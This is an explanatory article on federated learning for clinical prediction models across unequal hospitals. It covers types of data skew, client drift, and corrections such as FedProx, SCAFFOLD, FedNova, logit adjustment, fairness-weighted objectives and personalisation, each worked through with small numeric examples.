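# Federated learning across unequal hospitals: how reliable are the clinical prediction models?

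## What is federated learning, and how do hospitals' data differ?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held in several places, without moving the data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the trained copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data on mobile phones, such as typed messages and photographs. In medicine, the participants, or clients, are hospitals, imaging sites or sometimes the care units of a single hospital. They usually train a clinical prediction model, which takes a patient's laboratory values, ECG or scan and returns the probability of a diagnosis or of an outcome such as death in hospital.

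### Why hospitals do not simply pool their records

Copying all the hospitals' records into one database and training a model there often fails, although it would be simpler than federated learning. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Storage and computing costs are concentrated in one place, the hospitals have to negotiate many data-sharing agreements, and one security failure exposes every hospital's patients. Privacy law, chiefly HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, also restricts the transfer of records.

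Training a model on only their own data is a poor alternative for many hospitals. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, had only about a tenth of them. For a rare disease, no single hospital may have enough patients to build an accurate model.

A hospital still has legal duties when its records stay on site. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, points out that under the GDPR these records usually remain personal data, as will often be the case for the model updates the hospital sends out. Updates can contain information about the patients whose records were used, particularly when the dataset is small or the disease is rare. Federated learning therefore reduces how much patient data moves around, but does not by itself make the data anonymous.

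### One communication round

Training proceeds in communication rounds. A model is, in the end, a long list of numbers (its weights), and the server holds the current list, w^t, at the start of round t. Then:

1. The server sends w^t to the clients.
2. Each client k starts from w^t and trains on its own records, typically for a few passes, which gives it a new list w_k^(t+1).
3. The clients send their new lists back.
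4. The server combines them into w^(t+1), and the next round begins.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w^(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k^(t+1)

Here n_k is the number of training cases at client k, and n is the total across all clients. For example, one hospital might have 900 cases and another 100. If a model weight is 2.0 at the first hospital and 1.0 at the second after a round of local training, the server sets it to 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.9.

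FedAvg uses these proportions because it aims to minimise the average error over all patients, Σ_k (n_k / n) · F_k(w), where F_k(w) is the model's average error on client k's cases. A hospital with 2% of the cases therefore has 2% of the influence. If every client took only one training step per round, using all its records, averaging the local models would give the same result as one step on the pooled records. But communication is slow, so clients take many steps between averages, and the two results generally differ. Each local model moves towards the optimum for its own data, a problem called client drift.

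Whether averaging two neural networks produces a useful model can depend on their starting weights. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random weights, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same weights, it performed better on the full training set than either original network. Step 1 gives all clients the same starting weights in every round.

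Judging a federated model requires two other models for comparison. A local model is trained on one hospital's data alone, and is what that hospital would have without joining. A pooled model is trained on all the records in one place, as if hospitals could share them freely. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained all three kinds to detect whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the nerve canal of the lower jaw on a dental X-ray. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the local models averaged about 0.67, the federated model scored 0.757 and the pooled model scored 0.831.

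Most people expect that ordering, but the size of the gaps needs careful interpretation. The clients were eight dentists, not hospitals, and each had labelled between 613 and 793 public images. The test set mixed images from all eight, so each local model was tested mostly on other clients' cases. A hospital deciding whether to join wants to know how its local model performs on its own patients, and the model would probably perform better on them.

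### How hospitals' data differ

Let x be the data the model receives about a patient, y the label it should predict, and P_i(x, y) how often each combination occurs at hospital i. This distribution equals both P_i(x | y)·P_i(y) and P_i(y | x)·P_i(x). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, uses these factors to classify the ways clients can differ.

Label skew means that P_i(y) ≠ P_j(y) while P(x | y) is the same. The diagnosis or outcome is more common at one hospital than at another, but patients who have it look the same at both. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, assembled a federation of 49 American hospitals from intensive-care records, and in-hospital mortality ranged from 5.3% to 17.5% across the hospitals. Among 12 care units of one Boston hospital, it ranged from 0.3%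 to 20.3%.

Quantity skew means that hospitals hold different numbers of records (n_i ≠ n_j). It was mild among the 49 hospitals, which held between 808 and 5,499 stays each, but in the Boston federation the emergency department alone held 78.7% of all stays. Hospitals can differ in size even if their patients are otherwise identical, though in practice patients seldom are.

Feature skew means that the distribution of inputs differs between hospitals, P_i(x) ≠ P_j(x), while the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y | x), is the same. For example, one hospital may have a newer scanner, a different imaging protocol or older patients.

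In the case of concept differences, P_i(y | x) ≠ P_j(y | x) while P(x) is the same: two hospitals would label the same findings differently, perhaps because their guidelines differ or their radiologists do. (The vocabulary is a mess here. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this "concept shift" and keeps "concept drift" for cases where the same label looks different from place to place. Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew*, use "concept drift" for the labelling problem.)

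It can be hard to tell from the outside whether hospitals label differently or have different cases. Four of the dentists in the wisdom-tooth study labelled images from the same public dataset. One marked an overlap in 12.3% of images, and the other three in 36% to 41%. The gap could come from the labelling or from the images, since each dentist saw different ones. When all eight dentists labelled the same 50 images as a check, the lowest agreement did not involve the dentist with the 12.3% rate. In a real federation, nobody could compare the hospitals' images side by side to find the cause.

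Each definition above varies one factor and holds the rest fixed, but hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, which Leclercq and colleagues call "mixed skew". In their skin-lesion data from six centres, the largest centre has 12,413 images and the smallest has 437. One diagnosis accounts for 34% of the images at the largest centre and 94% at the second largest. The fifth largest has no examples of five of the eight diagnoses.

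The distinctions still matter because they call for different remedies. Under pure feature skew, a single model that learns P(y | x) is in principle right for every hospital. When hospitals label the same findings differently, no single model can be right for all of them, so it may be unavoidable to adapt the model somewhat to each hospital, which is called personalisation.

Label skew can make a model's risk estimates wrong even when a warning sign is equally informative at every hospital. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of patients who die and 20% of those who survive. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has an 18% risk of death at a hospital where mortality is 5.3%, and a 46% risk where mortality is 17.5%. A model that uses only the sign would give both patients the same risk, so it cannot be correct at both hospitals.

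### The FeTS++ brain-tumour cohort

*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition for 2027 whose data show how large these differences can be. One of its two tasks is to tell glioma from meningioma, the two most common primary brain tumours in adults, on MRI scans. The organisers simulate the federation in software but assign each case to the institution it came from. This is called a natural partition, whereas in a synthetic partition researchers divide one dataset among invented clients.

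The training cases come from 26 sites. The largest site has 542 cases and the smallest has 4, so FedAvg gives the largest about 135 times as much weight as the smallest. Nineteen sites have fewer than 50 cases. The label skew is even worse. Sixteen sites have only gliomas, two have only meningiomas, and the other eight have a heavily unbalanced mix.

At 18 of the 26 sites, a person or a model could therefore name the tumour without error just by knowing which hospital the scan came from. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes how a model can fail by relying on hospital-specific markers or differences in image resolution instead of signs of disease.

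A brain scan can also be used to identify the hospital it came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank MRI scans from six research centres to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, which leaves little more than a blur. A simple classifier still identified the centre with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.33 when identifying the patient's sex from the same shrunken scans. The scans came from autism research, still included the skull and were not aligned to a common template. The FeTS++ organisers remove the skull and align every scan, which may well erase some of the information that identifies the centre, so 0.95 is not an estimate for tumour scans.

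Federated training does little to stop a model from using the shortcut. At a glioma-only hospital, "glioma" is always the right answer, so local training there cannot teach the model what a meningioma looks like. Once the server averages these models with those from other sites, any feature that separates glioma hospitals from meningioma hospitals will reduce the overall error, whether it comes from the tumour or the scanner. Testing on patients from the same hospitals in the same proportions would mostly miss the problem, but a meningioma patient scanned at a previously glioma-only hospital might reveal it. Tang and colleagues published the design before any results, so it is not yet known how many entries will rely on the shortcut.

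### Measuring performance

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Say two patients died, with predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survived, with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The model ranks five correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

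In a federation, the AUROC depends heavily on which pairs of patients are compared. Suppose one hospital has only glioma patients, another has only meningioma patients, and a model recognises only the scanner. Across all patients, the model ranks every pair correctly and its AUROC is 1. Within either hospital there are no pairs to rank, so the AUROC is undefined. Less extreme label skew has a smaller effect of the same kind. For example, a model that gives every patient their hospital's average mortality will score above 0.5 across all patients but exactly 0.5 at each hospital.

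AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. The warning sign from the earlier example has a recall of 80% at both hospitals, but its precision is 18% at one and 46% at the other because deaths are rarer at the first. Tertulino and colleagues consider AUPRC the more informative measure when the outcome is rare. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, disagree because they think it has no clear interpretation and neglects the patients whom the model correctly does not flag. AUPRC can still be useful for ranking two models on the same patients, but it is a poor guide for comparing hospitals, since a lower value may mean only that the outcome was rarer there.

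Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a model identifies correctly, averaged over the classes. With 95 gliomas and 5 meningiomas, a model that always predicts glioma has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy is therefore a sensible choice for FeTS++. It is a weaker guide to clinical decisions because it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for ovarian tumours with a recommended cut-off of 10% risk, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly operated on.

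Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but its predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers, when 434 of the women had cancer. Recalibration, which corrects the risks using new data, can often fix this.

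### Fairness between hospitals and between patients

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "fairness" in this field. Site fairness is similar performance across hospitals, while group fairness is similar performance across groups of patients, such as those defined by sex, age or race. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers set a different target for sites and try to make performance at the worst-served site as good as possible.

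A model can perform equally well across hospitals but not across sexes, or the reverse. If two hospitals have the same mix of patients and a model detects 80% of sick women and 60% of sick men at each, it performs equally well at both hospitals but worse for men. If it detects 90% of cases at one hospital and 60% at the other, for men and women alike, it performs equally well for both sexes but worse at the second hospital.

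Patient groups are not spread evenly over hospitals, so when most patients of one group attend the hospital where the model does badly, a gap in performance between hospitals becomes a gap between groups. Li and colleagues built a chest X-ray benchmark from two American collections, one with more White and younger patients, the other with more Asian and female patients. They sampled both so that 40.5% of the images in each showed disease. This keeps differences in prevalence from distorting the comparison between groups, but it also removes the label skew that would exist between real hospitals.

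## Why does averaging go wrong when hospitals are unequal, and what do the corrections change?

When hospitals differ and train for several steps between averages, FedAvg usually does not reach the model with the lowest average error over all patients. An example with two hospitals and a single-weight model shows why, and what each correction changes.

### Client drift with two hospitals

Hospital A has 80% of the training cases and hospital B has 20%. The model has one weight, w, and the average error at hospital k is

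F_k(w) = ½ · a_k · (w − b_k)²

Hospital k's error is lowest at w = b_k, and a_k sets how steeply it rises on either side. Hospital A has a = 1 and b = 0, and hospital B has a = 4 and b = 1.

Averaged over all patients, the error is 0.8 · F_A(w) + 0.2 · F_B(w). Its slope, 0.8w + 0.8(w − 1), is zero at w = 0.5, which is the best shared value and the one that training on the pooled records would reach. It lies halfway between the two hospitals' own best values because B has a quarter as many patients as A, but its error rises four times as steeply.

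FedAvg gives a different result if each hospital trains until its own error stops falling. Hospital A then sends back 0 and hospital B sends back 1, whatever value they started from. The server computes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and every later round gives 0.2 again. This result no longer depends on how steeply each hospital's error rises away from its optimum, because a fully trained local model shows only where the optimum is.

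In this example, the drift from w = 0.5 to w = 0.2 lowers the error at A from 0.125 to 0.02 but raises it at B from 0.5 to 1.28. The average over patients rises from 0.2 to 0.272. Drift does not always hurt the small hospital, though. If a were 4 at A and 1 at B, the best shared value would be about 0.06, but FedAvg would still settle at 0.2, which is too close to B's optimum.

Hospitals seldom train to the end in every round. Suppose each takes τ gradient steps of size η. One step multiplies the distance to b_k by 1 − ηa_k, so FedAvg settles where

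Σ_k p_k · [1 − (1 − ηa_k)^τ] · (w − b_k) = 0

with p_k = n_k/n, the hospital's share of the cases. For η = 0.1, the solution is 0.5 with one local step, 0.36 with five and 0.22 with twenty. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) gives a handy approximation for errors of this quadratic form: the limit depends mainly on η(τ − 1). Smaller local steps therefore reduce the drift, but training then needs more communication rounds.

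Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that FedAvg's error after a given number of rounds has a lower bound that grows with the disagreement between the clients' gradients. This bound holds even if every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all its data, so increasing participation or reducing gradient noise would not remove it.

Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, worked out the limit for ordinary least-squares regression, with any number of weights and clients. It generally differs from the pooled solution as soon as clients take more than one step. They found one special case in which the drift disappears, namely when all clients have the same optimum, but then, as they remark, there would be little point in federating. (Their own method has the correct limit, but the theory covers only convex problems, which excludes neural networks.)

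Missing the optimum does not always make a model much worse. In simulations for *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021), FedAvg with five or ten local steps missed the optimum of the pooled training error, but it estimated the true parameters almost as accurately as training with a single step. However, the simulations had only one set of true parameters, which fits hospitals that have different patients but where the same findings imply the same risk. The result is less reassuring when hospitals label their data differently, because each hospital then has its own true parameters.

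### FedProx limits how far a hospital can move

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced FedProx for networks of phones and other devices, some of which run out of battery or time before they finish a round. It accepts their unfinished work, and it adds a penalty to each client's training error for moving away from the model the server sent:

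h_k(w) = F_k(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − w^t‖²

The server then averages as before. The paper reported test accuracy that was, on average, 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's in its most heterogeneous settings. Part of that gap arose because FedAvg dropped devices that did not finish their training, which matters less for hospitals because their computers have a reliable power supply.

In the two-hospital example, the local optimum becomes (a_k·b_k + μw^t)/(a_k + μ). With μ = 1, A sends back w^t/2 and B sends back (4 + w^t)/5, so the server's new value is 0.44w^t + 0.16. Starting from 0, successive rounds give 0.16, 0.23 and 0.26. The values converge to 0.16/0.56, or about 0.29, which is still below the correct value of 0.5 but closer to it than FedAvg's 0.2.

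A larger μ moves the limit closer to 0.5, to 0.44 for μ = 10 and 0.49 for μ = 100, but it also slows training. Each round leaves 44% of the remaining distance to the limit with μ = 1, 87% with μ = 10 and 98% with μ = 100. The penalty shortens every hospital's move without correcting its direction, so A still moves toward 0 and B toward 1. FedProx can therefore make training more stable, but it approaches the right answer only as local training shrinks to almost nothing.

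### SCAFFOLD corrects the direction

Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy changes every local step. In SCAFFOLD, hospital k holds an estimate c_k of its own gradient at the shared model, and the server holds the average c = Σ_k p_k · c_k. (The original paper weights all clients equally and notes that its results extend to other weights.) Starting from the shared model, each hospital repeats the update

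y ← y − η · (g_k(y) − c_k + c)

where y is its local model and g_k(y) is its gradient there. The correction removes the part of the gradient that is peculiar to the hospital and adds the average over all hospitals.

At w = 0.5, hospital A's gradient is 0.5 and hospital B's is −2, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0. The corrected gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 at A and −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 at B, so neither hospital changes w. FedAvg and FedProx lack this property. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that makes every client's corrected gradient zero at the shared optimum.

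SCAFFOLD also reaches 0.5 from other starting points. At 0.2, where FedAvg was stuck, the gradients are 0.2 for A and −3.2 for B, and their weighted average is −0.48. If both hospitals train until their corrected gradients are zero, A moves up to 0.68, although its own optimum is 0, and B moves to 0.32. The server's weighted average of these is 0.61. The next two rounds give 0.46 and 0.51, and the values continue to approach 0.5.

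The correction is exact only at the model the server sent. It stays fixed during the round while the local model changes, so long local training can overshoot. If B's steepness were 16 instead of 4, the best shared value would be 0.8, but if the hospitals trained to the end each round, the shared model would overshoot that value by more each time and never settle. Shorter local training or smaller steps would fix this.

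The local training algorithm matters for the same reason. When Tertulino and colleagues combined SCAFFOLD with Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step based on the size of its recent gradients, the model collapsed within three rounds on their Boston federation. They explain that the rescaling turned SCAFFOLD's constant correction into a steady push at every step, and the emergency department took more than 1,500 steps per round. SCAFFOLD worked well with plain gradient descent, but the best step size differed a hundredfold between their two federations.

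The correction also requires each hospital to store c_k between rounds, and it roughly doubles the size of the messages. Even a perfect correction only recovers the best *shared* model. At w = 0.5, hospital B still has an error of 0.5 because its optimum is 1, and no single value suits both hospitals.

### Larger hospitals also take more steps

So far, both hospitals have taken the same number of steps. In practice, a federation usually fixes the number of passes over the data, E, and the number of cases per step, B. Hospital k, with n_k cases, then takes about τ_k = E·n_k/B steps per round, so quantity skew gives large hospitals more steps as well as more weight. The emergency department in the Boston federation took its 1,500 steps in three passes over its data. By the same formula, the smallest care unit took about six steps.

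Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, showed what this does to FedAvg. It no longer minimises the average with weights p_k. When steps are small, its weights are in effect

p_k·τ_k / Σ_j p_j·τ_j

A hospital's number of local steps, τ_k, and its weight in the average are both proportional to its number of cases, n_k, so its influence grows with the square of its size. Hospital A, with 80% of the cases, gets 94% of the effective weight. With four scans per step, the largest FeTS++ site would take 135 steps for every step the smallest site takes. It also has 135 times the weight, so its influence could be about 18,000 times as large.

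That figure is an upper limit, because additional steps matter less once a hospital is near its own optimum. But the effect is separate from ordinary drift. If A takes four tiny steps for each one of B's, the two-hospital example settles at 0.2 even though the steps are too small for the drift described earlier. (That it is 0.2 again is a coincidence.)

Wang and colleagues proposed a simple repair called FedNova. The server divides each hospital's change, Δ_k = w_k^(t+1) − w^t, by its number of steps before averaging:

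w^(t+1) = w^t + (Σ_j p_j·τ_j) · Σ_k p_k · Δ_k/τ_k

FedNova reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for FedAvg, in a test on a standard set of small photographs divided among 16 artificial clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. But FedNova corrects only for unequal step counts. When all hospitals take the same number of steps, it is identical to FedAvg and drifts just as much.

This repair matters less for SCAFFOLD, because the corrected gradient is zero at the shared optimum, so a hospital's model stays there however many steps it takes. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, which also varied the number of passes from round to round, accuracy with a SCAFFOLD-type correction was 74.7% with or without the division. FedProx is in between. Its penalty dampens later steps, which brings the effective weights closer to p_k but again slows training.

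Uneven participation can distort the weights in a similar way. In *FedeRage*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) analysed a server that takes a plain average of whichever models arrive. A client's effective weight is then proportional to how often it takes part. In their illustration, three of five clients had a 30% chance of joining a round and the other two had a 5% chance, so a frequent participant had about six times the influence of an infrequent one. The resulting model fitted the infrequent participants badly. A hospital with an unreliable connection could lose influence this way even if nobody intended it.

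### Adaptive server steps

Another family of methods leaves local training alone and changes what the server does with the result. It treats the average change, Δ_t = Σ_k p_k·w_k^(t+1) − w^t, as if it were a gradient and takes an adaptive step:

w^(t+1) = w^t + η_s · m_t / (√v_t + ε)

Here η_s is the server's step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In FedAdam, m_t is a running average of the recent changes and v_t a running average of their squares:

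m_t = β₁·m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·Δ_t

v_t = β₂·v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·Δ_t²

FedAdagrad sets m_t = Δ_t and adds each round's Δ_t² to v_t. FedYogi is like FedAdam, except that v_t moves up or down by (1 − β₂)·Δ_t², so it changes more gradually when Δ_t² is much smaller than v_t.

The server performs these calculations separately for every weight in the model. Weights that change little from round to round get relatively larger steps, which can help weights that matter only for a rare diagnosis. The running average also smooths out changes whose direction varies between rounds.

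Adaptive servers don't correct client drift. When FedAvg has settled, Δ_t is zero, which gives an adaptive server no update to apply either. In the two-hospital example with full local training, Δ_t = 0.2 − w, so FedAdam, FedAdagrad and FedYogi all move w toward 0.2, the same wrong value that FedAvg reaches, though they may get there faster or more smoothly.

### When a hospital lacks a diagnosis

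Label skew especially damages the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn a scan into a list of features, z. For each diagnosis c, the last layer has a list of weights v_c and an offset β_c, and calculates a score s_c = v_c·z + β_c. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, q_c = e^(s_c) / Σ_j e^(s_j).

One training step on one patient changes the weights for diagnosis c as follows:

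v_c ← v_c + η · (1[y = c] − q_c) · z

The term 1[y = c] is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 otherwise. Training on a patient with the diagnosis moves v_c towards that patient's features, and training on any other patient moves it away from theirs. At a hospital where no patients have the diagnosis, every step therefore makes the diagnosis look less likely. This never quite stops, because q_c never quite reaches zero.

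Averaging does not cancel this out. Suppose two hospitals of equal size each train a model that has only an offset, so it predicts the same risk for everyone. The disease affects 50% of patients at one hospital and 1% at the other. After full local training, the offsets are the log-odds of these rates, 0 and −4.6. Their average, −2.3, corresponds to a risk of 9%, but 25.5% of all patients have the disease. If the second hospital had no cases, its offset would keep falling as long as it trained, lowering the average too.

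*Neural Collapse-Inspired Multi-Label Federated Learning under Label-Distribution Skew* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by not training the last layer. All hospitals use the same fixed vectors v_c, one for each diagnosis, with the same angle between every pair. A hospital without a diagnosis then cannot push that diagnosis's vector away. But local training still changes the features, and because the fixed layer does not supply the missing examples, a hospital's model can learn to produce features that point away from the vector of a diagnosis it never sees.

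### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, named after the scores s_c, which are also called logits, takes the local frequency of each diagnosis out of what the model has to learn. Let π_k(c) be the share of hospital k's patients who have diagnosis c. During training, the hospital calculates probabilities as

P_k(c | x) = π_k(c)·e^(s_c(x)) / Σ_j π_k(j)·e^(s_j(x))

This is Bayes' rule. The scores only need to capture how strongly the patient's findings favour each diagnosis, which is the same at every hospital under pure label skew. Each hospital supplies its own diagnosis frequencies. If a hospital has no cases of a diagnosis, π_k(c) is zero, so the predicted probability is zero and the harmful push disappears.

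For example, the warning sign from the previous section multiplies the odds of death by 4 at every hospital. A shared model can learn this number, and combining it with local mortality gives the correct risk at each hospital.

The adjustment assumes that patients with the same diagnosis look alike across hospitals. This assumption fails when hospitals use different scanners or label cases differently, or when one hospital receives only the most severe cases. A frequency of zero is also dangerous when the model is in use, because the hospital would never diagnose its first case. The hospital has to use a small positive number for π_k(c) instead, and that choice affects the predicted risk.

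Leclercq and colleagues tried a more flexible version, in which each centre learned to rescale and shift the scores: s_c′ = a_(k,c)·s_c + b_(k,c). This did not improve balanced accuracy on their skin-lesion data, possibly because a centre with no examples of a diagnosis cannot learn the right shift for it.

### Whose errors count

Even if training finds the exact minimum, someone has to decide which average to minimise. Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients, and a model's error rates there are 5%, 12% and 20%. The model makes 400 + 180 + 100 = 680 errors among 10,000 patients, an error rate of 6.8%, but the unweighted average of the three hospitals' error rates is 12.3%.

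Both numbers are correct. The patient-level average describes a patient drawn at random from the whole federation, and the hospital-level average describes a hospital drawn at random. Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, gives the identity that links them:

R_patient − R_hospital = Cov(n_k, R_k) / n̄

The patient-level average error rate equals R_hospital + Cov(n_k, R_k)/n̄. Here R_hospital is the unweighted average of the hospitals' error rates, n_k and R_k are the number of patients and the error rate at hospital k, n̄ is the mean number of patients per hospital, and Cov is the covariance across hospitals. The formula comes from dividing the mean of n_k·R_k, which is n̄·R_hospital + Cov(n_k, R_k), by n̄. In the example, the covariance is −184.4 and n̄ is 3,333, so the patient-level average is 5.5 percentage points lower than the hospital-level average. The two averages are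 equal when size and error rate are uncorrelated, and the patient-level average is lower when larger hospitals have lower error rates.

FedAvg is designed to minimize the average error rate across all patients. Cutting the largest hospital's error rate from 5% to 3.75% lowers that average by one percentage point, as much as eliminating every error at the smallest hospital. If the improvement at the largest hospital is easier to achieve, training will favor it.

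The two averages can also disagree about which model is better. If a second model has error rates of 4%, 14% and 25%, it lowers the patient-level average to 6.55% but raises the hospital-level average to 14.3%. A paper that reports only the patient-level average would show an improvement, even though the second model does worse at two of the three hospitals.

Shahid found that the choice of weighting matters on real data, in a study of how much of a scan to mark as possible tumour. The aim was to miss no more than 10% of the tumour on average. A single cut-off based on all patients' scans failed to meet this target at 8 of 20 institutions. When each institution calculated its own cut-off and the server averaged them by number of patients, about 8 still failed. Weighting each institution equally reduced this to fewer than 2, but the marked region grew from 1.4 to 2.3 times the size of the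 tumour. Small institution size did not explain every failure, since the patient-weighted cut-off also failed at an institution with 30% of all patients.

### Label-aware weights

A federation can depart from patient-level weights in several ways. Label-aware weighting gives more influence to hospitals with a large share of an uncommon diagnosis. Dege and Hoog Antink, in *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings*, tested a version called FedLA. If n_(k,c) is the number of cases with label c at hospital k, and there are C labels, its weights are

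ω_k = (1/C) · Σ_c [n_(k,c) / Σ_j n_(j,c)]

Suppose a large hospital has 880 normal ECGs and 20 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A small hospital has 20 normal ECGs and 80 with atrial fibrillation. FedAvg weights hospitals by their number of ECGs, so they get 0.9 and 0.1. Label-aware weighting averages each hospital's share of the normal ECGs and its share of those with atrial fibrillation. The large hospital has 97.8% of the normal ECGs and 20% of those with atrial fibrillation, so its weight is (0.978 + 0.2)/2 = 0.59. The small hospital's is (0.022 + 0.8)/2 = 0.41.

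If both hospitals had the same mix of diagnoses, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.1 again, so the method responds only to label skew. However, the small hospital's 41% weight applies to the whole network, including the parts unrelated to atrial fibrillation. With five labels, a hospital that has the only patient with one of them gets at least 20% of the weight because of that patient.

Label-aware weights do not remove client drift, because each hospital still trains towards its own optimum. They also change the objective, so training no longer minimizes the average error over patients. Consistent with this, Dege and Hoog Antink found that the best weighting depended on the hospital.

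### Worst-client objectives

Label-aware weights do not depend on how well the model performs. Other methods give more weight to the hospitals where it performs badly. Agnostic federated learning is the most extreme of these and minimises the error at the worst-served hospital:

min_w max_k F_k(w)

A milder method is q-FFL, which Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, compare with several alternatives. It minimises

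Σ_k p_k/(q + 1) · F_k(w)^(q+1)

The slope of this expression is Σ_k p_k·F_k(w)^q·F_k′(w), so each hospital's weight is multiplied by its current error to the power q. When q = 0, the expression is the usual objective, and as q grows, it approaches the worst-client objective.

The table shows what each objective would choose for hospitals A and B if training found its exact minimum.

| Objective | Best w | Error at A | Error at B |
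|---|---|---|---|
| Average over patients | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| q-FFL with q = 1 | 0.61 | 0.188 | 0.299 |
| Worst-served hospital | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Average over hospitals | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.080 |

Each row after the first improves B's result but worsens A's. In the last row, A's result is worse than B's, even though A has 80% of the patients. None of these rows is mathematically the correct answer.

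A worst-client objective works badly when a hospital's errors cannot be fixed. Suppose careless labelling adds 1 to hospital B's error whatever the model does. B then always has the highest error, so the objective is lowest at w = 1. There, B's error is 1, all of it from the labels, and A's has risen from 0.222 to 0.5. The objective does not distinguish a hospital that the model serves badly from one whose data are bad. Kharaghani and colleagues add that worst-client training can still leave large gaps between the other clients and works best when there are few of them.

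It is also possible to penalise the differences between hospitals directly. With F̄(w) for the average error over K hospitals, the objective becomes

F̄(w) + (λ/2K) · Σ_k (F_k(w) − F̄(w))²

A penalty like this can shrink the gaps by making predictions worse at the best-served hospital without improving them elsewhere. When Kharaghani and colleagues judge fairness, they guard against this by comparing only models whose average error is close to the lowest possible.

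Rahimi and Kalogerias's method, FedeRage, is aimed at hospitals that have high errors or seldom take part. Each client minimises a mixture of its mean error and its conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean over the worst share α of errors:

(1 − γ) · mean + γ · CVaR_α

The server can run the method without information on how often each client takes part. However, guaranteed progress is slower, because the bound on the remaining error grows by a factor of up to (1 − γ) + γ/α. This factor is 5.5 for an even mixture (γ = 0.5) that focuses on the worst 10% (α = 0.1). Mislabelled patients also tend to have some of the largest errors, so the method may give them more weight along with the patients it is meant to help.

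### Personalisation

All the methods so far produce one shared model, though some adjust its scores locally. In the two-hospital example, no shared value can bring both hospitals' errors to zero. Personalisation instead gives each hospital its own version of the model.

The simplest way is fine-tuning, where a hospital trains the finished shared model a little longer on its own records. With enough training, A would reach 0 and B would reach 1. But the model can overfit, learning the quirks of a few patients instead of patterns that hold for the next ones. The smallest FeTS++ site has four cases, so long fine-tuning there would fit the model to those four people.

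Ditto limits this risk by pulling the personal model v_k towards the shared model w*:

min_v F_k(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w*‖²

This is the FedProx formula with different letters, but in Ditto the hospital keeps its solution for its own patients instead of sending it to the server for averaging, and the server trains w* separately. With λ = 1 and w* = 0.5, hospital A gets a personal value of 0.25 and hospital B gets 0.9. Their errors are 0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.125 and 0.5 for the best shared model. A hospital with few cases needs a larger λ but has little data for choosing it.

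Personalisation also makes the choice of averaging method less important. If FedAvg had drifted to w* = 0.2, Ditto would still give B a value of 0.84 instead of 0.9. Similarly, in Tertulino and colleagues' Boston federation, one pass of fine-tuning brought all seven methods they compared to within 0.006 AUROC of each other.

A third approach divides the network into shared weights w and local weights v_k, which never leave the hospital:

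min over w, v_1, …, v_K of Σ_k (n_k/n) · F_k(w, v_k)

Methods differ in which layers they keep local. FedBN keeps the normalisation layers local, which rescale features inside the network, so it suits hospitals with different scanners. FedPer and FedRep keep the last layers local, which suits hospitals that differ in how common diagnoses are or how they label them.

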